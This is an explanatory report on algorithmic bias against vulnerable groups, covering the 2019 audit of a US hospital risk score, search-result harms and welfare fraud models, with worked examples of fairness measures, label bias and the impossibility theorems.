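# Algorithmic bias against vulnerable groups: the evidence from healthcare risk prediction, search results and public-service automation

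## What the three cases are and how unequal treatment is measured

Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in software output that disadvantages some groups of people. This report covers bias in automated decision systems, which are programs that make decisions about people or influence those decisions by scoring, ranking or flagging people. Hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, search engines use them to order what people see, and governments use them to choose which benefit claims to check. Research on bias in these systems grew quickly in the late 2010s. Much of it concerns vulnerable groups, meaning people who share a trait or situation (such as race, disability, a migration background or poverty) that exposes them to unequal treatment or makes errors more harmful to them. For example, a payment that arrives three weeks late can cause a household without savings to miss the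 rent.

Three works from 2018 and 2019 made the subject widely known, each about a different kind of system.

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems buy commercial software that scores their patients and helps allocate places to those with the highest scores. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared Black and white patients at an academic hospital, using their scores from one of the largest of these tools, the data behind the scores and the patients' later health records.

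Safiya Umoja Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is mostly about Google. In 2010 Noble, who trained in library and information science, typed "black girls" into the search engine while looking for things to interest her stepdaughter and nieces. She then spent years collecting results for that phrase and others that name women and girls of colour. She read a few cases closely, asking what impression the first page of results would give a stranger of the people in the query, and whose interests it serves.

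In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks examined three systems used in public services for poor Americans, which she also described to Knowledge at Wharton. Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract in 2006 that replaced local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. This system automated paperwork and made no predictions, so most of what follows about scores does not apply to it. Los Angeles adopted a registry in 2013 that ranks homeless people for housing by their answers to a survey. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, fitted a statistical model to records it had kept since 1999. The model scores children reported to the abuse and neglect hotline, and staff use the scores to help choose which reports to investigate. European governments have also built models to detect welfare fraud, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom,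 has examined such systems in five countries.

### From data to decision

Developers build the hospital score and the typical welfare fraud score in the same way. They begin with records of people whose outcomes they know. From each record they take features, the facts the program may use, and a label, the recorded outcome it must learn to predict. A learning program then looks for the rule, called the model, that best predicts the label from the features. Given a new person with features x, the model returns a risk score r(x). In the simplest case r(x) estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), the chance that someone with those features has the outcome Y. The notation comes from *Classification*, a chapter in the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Somebody then sets a threshold t, and the system flags everyone whose score exceeds t.

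The features for the hospital score were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, all taken from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer left out race. The label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score went onto the list for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the software sent the primary care doctor background on the patient and a prompt to consider enrolment.

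Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications, tried it on live cases in 2023 and then shelved it. Its training labels came from past investigations, in which caseworkers had judged whether an application was worth investigating. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The model used 15 features, which did not explicitly include gender or racial background. It sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit the home.

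Both labels are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something else. The hospital wanted to find sick people but predicted spending. Amsterdam wanted to find incorrect applications but predicted what its caseworkers had thought of earlier ones. Many of the problems in later cases start with this substitution. The two thresholds also work differently. A percentile fixes how many people get flagged, whatever their condition, while a fixed score such as 0.56 lets the number of flags rise and fall with the applicants. Neither threshold follows from the data alone, because someone has to judge how harmful a wrong flag is compared with a missed case. *Classification* explains that the best threshold depends on that comparison.

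A person usually makes the final decision, at least on paper, but how much that is worth depends on what the person knows when reviewing a case. The hospital's doctors knew why they had been given a patient's name, but reviewers at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) are told less. The department uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, it trained the model on its data about past fraudulent claims. An employee reviews every request that the model scores as high risk, but DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that the employee sees no risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a random control group. This blinding makes it harder for reviewers simply to defer to the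 score. The random cases also give some idea of how often requests that nobody singled out turn out to be fraudulent.

### Why search results need different measures

A search engine also scores and ranks, but no later outcome shows whether its ranking was right. Whether a benefit claimant misstated an income is a matter of fact, but the query "black girls" has no correct first result, since a parent, a historian and a teenager might each want a different page. Anyone counting errors in the ranking must first decide what a good page would be.

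In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish allocational from representational harm, a distinction that much of the field uses. Allocational harm occurs when people in a social group unfairly lose access to important opportunities or resources, such as a job, a loan or a place in a care programme. Representational harm occurs when a system's output changes what people understand, believe or feel about a group, and so changes the group's standing in society. Their examples of representational harm include Noble's book and research on the men and women who appear in image results for "doctor". Representational harm affects every member of the group, including people who have never used the system, so it cannot be measured by counting wronged individuals.

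*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) traces the term "allocative harm" in machine learning to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and credits Eubanks's book with making it popular.

One system can cause both allocative and representational harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) discusses software whose output leaves women out of leadership and high-prestige professions. This reinforces a stereotype and may also contribute to unfair hiring. Researchers have built more measures for allocative harm than for representational harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ethics measures for AI, counted 198 that relate to allocative harm and 104 that relate to representational harm, with some measures falling under both.

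Katzman and colleagues sorted the existing measures for image-tagging software into five families, three of which can be applied to search with little change. Researchers can look for outputs they have judged offensive in advance, compare how often each group appears with a reference share, or change one trait in the input while holding everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. All three require a value judgement before any counting starts. For example, if 40% of the doctors in a country are women, researchers must decide whether 40% or half of the pictures should show women. Katzman and colleagues add that a study's choice of measure doesn't reveal which harm the researchers had in mind.

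### Counting errors in a flagging system

Unequal treatment is easier to measure when a true outcome exists, though there can still be several answers. Suppose a benefits office uses a score to flag claims for investigation. It deals with two groups of 100 people each, and someone knows the truth about every claim.

| Number of people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim contains an error, system flags it (true positive) | 10 | 30 |
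| Claim is correct, system flags it (false positive) | 10 | 10 |
| Claim contains an error, system misses it (false negative) | 10 | 20 |
| Claim is correct, system leaves it alone (true negative) | 70 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 20% in group A and 50% in group B. The same counts give four measures, where TP, FP and TN stand for true positives, false positives and true negatives.

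| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20/100 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% | B |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/80 = 12.5% | 10/50 = 20% | B |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% | neither |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 10/20 = 50% | 30/40 = 75% | A |

The system investigates one in five honest claimants in group B and one in eight in group A. These are the false positive rates, and by this measure the system treats B worse. But half of the investigations in group A are of honest claimants, compared with a quarter in group B. This proportion is the false discovery rate, or one minus precision, and by this measure the system treats A worse. The false positive share is the same for both groups, because ten in every hundred people in each are investigated needlessly.

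I̶t̶ is tempting to suspect that convenient numbers produced the split.

These measures can also conflict in real systems. In Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of Amsterdam's model, the model wrongly flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, against 25.86% of Dutch ones, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong (a false discovery rate of 39.60%, against 33.33%). Such conflicts arise because base rates differ between groups. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it thought this spread the burden of needless investigation evenly, and it considered the false discovery rate mainly a matter of efficiency.

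The measures also need different data. Computing a flag rate takes only a list of flags and the group sizes. Precision and the false positive share require the outcomes of flagged cases, which an office learns when it investigates them. The false positive rate also requires outcomes for people the system did not flag, which an office never collects if it investigates only flagged claims. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are recorded only for people whom an earlier decision selected.

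Calibration concerns the score itself, before any threshold is applied. A score is calibrated across groups if a given value means the same average outcome in each. Obermeyer and colleagues write this for white (W) and Black (B) patients as E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], where R is the score, Y the outcome and E the average. *Classification* has a stricter version, which requires that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, in every group, and likewise for other scores. For a yes-or-no flag, calibration requires equal precision. The invented office fails this test because a flag means a 50% chance of an error in one group and 75% in the other. Whether a score is calibrated depends on which outcome is checked. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score they studied against spending and, separately, against health.

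*Classification* warns that the word "positive" can mislead in this literature. In a fraud check, a flag is a burden, so the concern is people who are wrongly flagged (false positives). In the hospital programme, a flag brings help, so the concern is sick patients whom the score misses (false negatives). If the invented table described patients in need of care, the system would miss 10 of 20 (50%) in group A and 20 of 50 (40%) in group B, so group A would have the stronger complaint.

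### Disparity, bias and unlawful discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, and it doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. To assess a disparity, DWP divides one group's rate by that of a comparator group and calls the result "notable" if it falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25, a version of the four-fifths rule. It does this for the flag rate and for precision, the share of flags that a human reviewer confirms. If a group is flagged more often and its flags are also confirmed more often, DWP takes that as a sign that the model is working.

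In the invented office, with group A as the comparator, the ratios are 2.0 for flags and 1.5 for precision. Both are above 1, so the model would pass DWP's test. But honest claimants in group B would be 1.6 times as likely to be investigated as those in group A, which neither ratio shows. The method is a reasonable use of the data an agency has, but it does not measure whether innocent people in each group run the same risk.

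Bias is a stronger term than disparity. It is best reserved for a difference that comes from how someone built or used the system, such as a label that tracks the truth less well for one group, rather than from a real difference in the outcome. Unlawful discrimination is stronger still, and is a legal term. FRA, the European Union's agency for fundamental rights, separates the two when it describes bias in algorithms as "potentially leading to discrimination". European and British law forbid indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage that the rule's user cannot justify. Britain's Equality Act protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, but not poverty. The American categories that *Classification* lists also leave out poverty. Many of the people in Eubanks's book therefore have no direct claim as poor people, however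 badly a system treats them.

The related American doctrine, disparate impact, allows a finding of discrimination without proof of intent. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) reduces it to whether a hiring screen measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The Justice Department, by contrast, accused the EEOC in June of breaking civil rights law itself by issuing guidelines that in effect pressed employers to consider race in hiring and promotion, as CBS News reported in *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* (2026).

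Other departments have dropped the disparate impact doctrine from their own rules. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) covers the change for schools, where a policy that disproportionately harms one group now counts as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that makes the same change for health care under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes. A hospital score that omits race and was not designed to hurt anyone looks very hard to challenge on a test of intent, though the rule change would not alter the size of the disparity.

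### The kinds of evidence

Studies of these systems differ mainly in what the researchers could get hold of, and that limits what each can show.

- An inside audit, with access to inputs, scores and outcomes, can measure errors by group and trace a disparity to the step that produced it.
- Replications in health care can show whether a result holds for other scores and hospitals, and trials of the extra care can show whether missing out on it cost patients anything.
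- An outside audit, which sends queries to a system and records what comes back, can document a disparity on a given date but, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, leaves its cause to guesswork.
- A controlled experiment that varies one trait at a time can show that the trait itself changed the output.
- Fieldwork among claimants and caseworkers can show what a system does to people's lives, including harms that no database records, though not how common they are.
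- Official inquiries and court cases can force out documents and settle whether one particular system broke the law.
- Reconstruction of a fraud score from disclosed code can show which features raise a person's score, and it yields error rates only if real outcomes come with the code.
- Government records can show, across a whole population, which groups a system selects, without showing whether the selection was justified.
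- In child welfare, design audits can expose the choices inside a score, while before-and-after studies can estimate what changed once staff began to use it, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

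## How bias enters a system, and why fairness measures conflict

Theorists can use small invented examples to show where unequal treatment might come from before anyone audits a real system, but these examples cannot show how common a problem is in practice.

### Labels that mislead

Suppose a council wants to offer home help to older people who are struggling, and trains a model on the hours of help that people claimed in the past. The claim form exists only in English, which many people in group B read poorly, so people in group B claim 20% fewer hours than equally needy people in group A. A model that predicts claimed hours accurately will rank people in group B too low. This is label bias, which occurs when the relationship between the label (here, claimed hours) and the real quantity of interest (need) differs between groups.

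In symbols, let Y be the hours a person needs and L the hours that person claims, with L = Y in group A and L = 0.8Y in group B. Assume the model predicts the label equally well in both groups, so that a score of r means an average of r claimed hours in each:

E[L | R = r, A] = E[L | R = r, B] = r

Dividing by the share of need that each group claims gives the average need behind the same score:

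E[Y | R = r, A] = r, but E[Y | R = r, B] = r / 0.8 = 1.25r

At a score of 8, people in group A need 8 hours of help and people in group B need 10. An auditor who compared scores with claimed hours would find nothing wrong, and more data of the same kind would not help. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, call a label biased if, even with the best possible prediction of it, the groups have different true outcomes at the same score. They warn that fitting a separate model for each group, a common repair, can introduce unfairness because the models reproduce a biased label more accurately.

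Spending as a label for illness is the best-known real case, and arrest as a label for crime is another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a fairness audit that relies on arrests can mislead.

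Adding features to a model can make it less accurate under label bias, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often assume that extra features do no harm because the learning program will ignore the useless ones. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. They are also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will raise their score when it ought to lower it. Leaving out the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting crime, even though it becomes worse at predicting arrest.

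Their general rule is to drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it rises with the label and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes the feature enters the model linearly. When the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to include every feature still holds.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the idea on two datasets. The first covered 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, with real rearrests but simulated crimes, since nobody has a full record of who offends. Whether location helped depended on how they assumed it was related to crime, and a developer cannot learn from this exercise which assumption to make. The second was a synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which measures health as well as spending. They trained two models to predict future costs,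 one on 150 features and the other on the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, whatever the size of the programme, and it enrolled more Black patients. The hospital data provide the better test because the models can be checked against a measure of health, not just the cost label.

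### Missing records and stand-ins

Selective labels distort training data even when every observed outcome is recorded correctly. Suppose a fraud office receives 1,000 claims from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, and 10% of the claims from each area contain an error. Staff investigate 500 random claims from the north and 50 from the south, and find 50 errors and 5. If the office records every uninvestigated claim as correct, the recorded error rate will be 5% in the north and 0.5% in the south. Training only on investigated claims would fix this example, but real investigators choose cases that look suspicious, which are a poor guide to the rest. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives similar examples from business. The lender Upstart knows about defaults only among people who received loans, and the hiring firm HireVue trains its models on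 people whom employers have already hired.

Earlier decisions can also change the outcomes a model learns from. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. Their risk was lower because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had used the score to withhold that treatment, it would have removed the reason their risk was low.

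Public agencies know more about some people than others. If two families have the same troubles but one uses a public clinic and the other pays a private therapist, a government model that counts contacts with services might find six for the first and none for the second. Wang and colleagues raise this problem with Allegheny County's child welfare score, whose data leave out better-off families who rely on private insurance. Poor data can also keep people from getting high scores. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a system that picks the highest scores will probably select too few of them. These people then miss out on help in a care programme, while in a fraud check they escape scrutiny and more of it falls on people with more records.

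Deleting a protected trait from the data often removes little of the bias. If 90% of the people in one postcode are migrants and 10% in another, a model without migration status can still score the first postcode higher, and most of those affected will be migrants. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make this point about race in the United States, where segregation links race to neighbourhood and high school. They add that deleting race can do harm. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black pupils, a model needs data on applicants' race to learn that these pupils earn better college grades than their letters suggest. Including race helps only if the label is fair, because a model trained on a biased label would use race to reproduce the bias.

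Developers also cannot remove every trace of group membership from a model's features and keep the model useful. Smola and Smola proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) that when base rates differ between groups, features that carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome at all. Developers can remove some of this information, but the model loses some accuracy.

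### Feedback, clicks and human decisions

Once a system is running, the cases it flags determine which outcomes enter the next round of training data. Suppose the fraud office now makes 100 investigations a year, 60 in the north and 40 in the south, and one claim in ten is still wrong in both districts. It finds 6 errors in the north and 4 in the south. If it divides next year's investigations in proportion to the errors found, it will repeat the 60–40 split, and each year's results will seem to confirm it. If it sends all its investigators to the district with more errors, it will collect no new data from the south. Counting errors per investigation would reveal the mistake, because the rate is 10% in both districts.

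Feedback can also work through the people being scored. Wang and colleagues suggest that members of a group that a hiring model assesses badly may stop applying, which leaves the model even fewer examples to learn from. When a court sets higher bail because a tool predicts reoffending, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

Search and advertising systems can learn from clicks and revenue. Suppose only 5% of the people who search for a phrase naming a minority belong to it. If 6% of searchers click on a lurid page and 4% on a factual one, a ranking by clicks will put the lurid page first, whatever members of the minority would prefer, and the top position will then bring it more clicks. A ranking by revenue would favour an advert that pays £1 a click and attracts 3% of viewers, earning 3p each time it appears, over one that pays 40p and attracts 6%, earning 2.4p. Kleinberg, Mullainathan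 and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ask whether a platform would show a football advert to an interested woman as readily as to an equally interested man, given that most of the audience is male.

The threshold can cause problems even if the ranking is good. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to detain before trial. Its developers drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. According to Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the thresholds are far too low there and courts detain too many people.

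Staff can then add a disparity of their own. A score might wrongly flag 100 people in each of two groups. If caseworkers cancel 40 of those flags in the first group but only 10 in the second, 60 people in the first group and 90 in the second face a needless investigation. An audit of the score alone would miss this difference.

### Why the measures conflict

Even with a perfect label and complete records, a system usually cannot produce equal results across groups on every fairness measure. Smola and Smola note that researchers studying educational and employment tests encountered this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. The current debate began with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk.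 Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the terms used for the benefits office, ProPublica was comparing false positive rates and Northpointe was comparing precision.

Chouldechova showed that both could be right. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of true cases that the system catches. The number of true positives is then p × N × TPR. Since precision is TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is TP × (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing that by (1 − p) × N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

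FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, only the first term differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table gives an example with two groups of 3,000 people, both with a precision of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 600 |
| True cases caught (70%) | 210 | 420 |
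| All flags (cases caught ÷ 0.6) | 350 | 700 |
| False positives | 140 | 280 |
| People without the outcome | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 11.7% |

An innocent person in the second group is more than twice as likely to be flagged, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the system catches the same share of true cases in each.

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. A developer in this position can let the groups differ in precision, in false positive rate or in the share of true cases missed. Equalizing both precision and false positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova therefore thinks it may be better in some cases to let precision differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold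 for each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. They require a score to be calibrated in each group. They also require people who have the outcome to get the same average score, x, in both groups, and people who do not have it to get the same average score, y. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

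p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

The same x and y have to satisfy this equation for two different values of p, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning perfect prediction. So all three conditions can hold together only if the score is never wrong or the base rates are equal. The proof applies whether the scores come from a computer or from a panel of judges or caseworkers.

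### What the theorem leaves open

Although the theorem rules out exact equality on all the measures, a developer can still improve several of them at once, and a more accurate model can reduce both kinds of error in both groups. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted the outputs of existing models and narrowed the gaps on three conflicting definitions of fairness simultaneously, with little loss of performance.

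Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable depending on the use. With a small tolerance, they found many possible models that came close to equality on precision, false positives and missed cases, even when base rates differed moderately. The formula supports this. If the first group in the table stays the same and the second has a precision and TPR of 0.65, the second group's false positive rate falls to 8.75%, and the two groups are within 5 percentage points of each other on all three measures. But an innocent person in the second group is still 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. When error rates are low, a tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative difference.

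The theorem also does not justify any particular disparity. A real gap may be larger than the base rates require, and the recorded base rates may themselves result from biased labels. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Smola and Smola also proved that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because groups whose data differ can always fail some further test.

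Using a separate threshold for each group can equalise error rates, but this is not always an improvement. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. If everyone flagged were investigated, this change would lead to more investigations of innocent people in the second group without sparing anyone in the first.

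*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection using lung cancer screening. With a single threshold of 2% risk, a common risk model misses 44% of Hispanic people who have the disease, 28% of Asian people, 13% of white people and 10% of Black people. To bring all four figures to about 15%, doctors would have to screen Hispanic people above 1.1% risk and Black people only above 2.3%. They would then scan some Hispanic people for whom the harms outweigh the benefits, and turn away some Black people who could expect to benefit. The objection is persuasive if the risk estimates are sound and screening really does become worthwhile for the patient at 2%. It carries over less easily to fraud checks, because the person investigated bears the burden and gets none of the benefit.

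### Should anyone make decisions this way?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects a job applicant may lie about the reason or not know it. With a model, investigators can check which outcome it was trained to predict, which data it used, and what score the same applicant would have received with one detail changed. They can then work out how much of a disparity comes from the choice of outcome, the inputs, or disadvantages that existed before anyone applied. They can also see when staff override the score.

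They also see a direct benefit in better predictions. In an earlier study of bail decisions in New York, some of the same researchers estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could in principle cut the number in jail by 42% without increasing crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates, would have gained most.

All of this depends on access. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want the law to require developers to keep their training data and records of design choices, and they warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect. Their argument is weakest for search engines and online advertising, where models change so quickly that the company may have no stored version to examine.

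Wang and colleagues agree that formal models can make discrimination more visible, but they object to using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding that person's treatment based on the prediction, a practice they call "predictive optimization". They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and tested eight important ones against seven objections. Several objections concern the problems with labels, data and unequal errors already described. Another is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a student who is likely to drop out because of a move to another city will gain little from extra tutoring. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise recommends designing and evaluating such systems as interventions, not as isolated prediction tasks.

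They also doubt that social outcomes are predictable enough to justify the effort, citing research in which a formula with two features did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137. A proper appeals process, with explanations that people can use, would also reduce the savings that developers promise. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system is justified before anyone uses it, so that critics no longer have to prove harm each time.

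Wang and colleagues say many of their findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute to secretive developers and a lack of research. Their definition leaves out Indiana's welfare automation and, by implication, Amsterdam's model, which learned to imitate caseworkers instead of predicting a future outcome.

The two sides are partly comparing algorithms with different alternatives. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues mostly compare them with unaided human judgement, which can be biased and is hard to inspect. Wang and colleagues also consider simple published rules and partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. If a care programme had 100 places and 400 eligible patients, a lottery would give each patient a 25% chance, and a biased label could not lower one group's odds. But the sickest patient would have no better chance than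 the healthiest, so the case for a lottery is strongest where a score would do little better than random guessing at telling them apart.

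## The 2019 audit of a hospital risk score

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the hospital score's bias to its label because they had access that auditors of commercial software rarely get. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis, and none of them took money from the company.

The hospital had signed risk-based contracts with health insurers. Such contracts make doctors and hospitals bear financial risk for the cost and quality of care, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. A hospital with such a contract can lose money when a patient with badly controlled diabetes needs intensive care, so it has a reason to pay for a nurse who might prevent that.

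Ideally, the care programme would take the patients it could help most. To find them, a hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme, which is difficult. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict needs. Even if the score finds these patients, the programme may not help them.

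### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers studied all the primary care patients these contracts covered between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Because the hospital scored everyone each year, they analysed the data by patient-year, with 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. All the patients had insurance, 71.2% through commercial policies and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. Patients had reported their own race to the hospital. Anyone who identified as Black counted as Black, and the main comparison left out people who gave another race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic.

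For each patient-year, the researchers compared the score with the patient's health in the year it was meant to predict, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, where patients were automatically put on the programme's list, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had about 26% more conditions, although the software rated the two groups as equally in need. There was also a gap among patients with lower scores, including those whose doctors were only asked to consider the programme.

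A count of conditions is a poor measure of how serious they are, since mild and severe diabetes each add one to the total. The researchers therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

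Using earlier clinical trials and long-running studies, the researchers calculated that differences of this size imply differences in the overall death rate of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. They did not count deaths at the hospital, so these figures are best read as a guide to how serious the gaps were.

The programme could have distorted the comparison by making enrolled patients much healthier, because their later health would then have been a poor test of the score that selected them. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. Enrolment was also rare, accounting for only 1.3% of the patient-years in the sample.

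### Why accurate predictions left sicker patients out

The score predicted spending, as its developer had trained it to do. When the researchers compared it with spending instead of health, they found little difference between Black and white patients with the same score. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

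The bias came from the link between illness and spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white ones. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers also controlled for which conditions patients had. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost, and so the same score. The home-help example works the same way, with claimed hours in place of spending.

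Black patients generated lower costs than white patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They averaged fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31, against 4.94 for white patients) but more emergency visits (0.35, against 0.19).

The data do not show why less money was spent on equally ill Black patients. Lack of insurance cannot explain it, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to two broad explanations in earlier research. One is poverty, which can keep insured people from care if they lack transport, cannot leave work or have nobody to look after their children. The other is race itself, through discrimination, mistrust or poor communication. They cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the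 recommended preventive care.

One pair of figures seems to contradict this account. Average spending on Black patients was higher, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. But Black patients were also sicker, with 1.90 active conditions on average against 1.20. An invented example shows how both things can be true:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost with one condition | $5,000 | $4,000 |
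| Yearly cost with three conditions | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of patients with three conditions | 25% | 50% |
| Average yearly cost | $6,750 | $7,000 |

In this example, Black patients cost less than white patients at each level of illness, but more on average because more of them are very ill. A rough calculation with the real figures shows the same pattern. Greater illness raised average spending on Black patients by about $2,700 a year, and lower spending at equal illness reduced it by about $1,800, leaving the observed difference of about $900.

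On average, Black patients had slightly higher scores than white patients, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off for automatic selection, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Their disadvantage appears only when selection is compared with how ill patients were. Selection rates alone would have suggested that the score favoured them.

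### What the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% means

The study's best-known figure is an estimate of what the Black share of the list would have been without this gap in the score. In a simulation, the researchers compared the number of chronic conditions in the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it. If the white patient had fewer, the Black patient took the white patient's place on the list. The researchers repeated this with each next pair until the two patients at the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, these swaps raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

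If 3% of patient-years clear the cut-off, the original score selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients in a given year. After the swaps, the figures would be about 11.7% and 1.8%.

No hospital has observed this change, which comes from a counterfactual simulation. The simulation is a poor forecast of what a better score would do because its swaps depend on how ill patients turned out to be in the year being predicted, which nobody knows when the score is calculated. The swaps also work in only one direction, so a very sick white patient just below the cut-off never gets a place. When the researchers trained a real model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients in its top 3% were Black, a large increase but far short of the simulated 46.5%.

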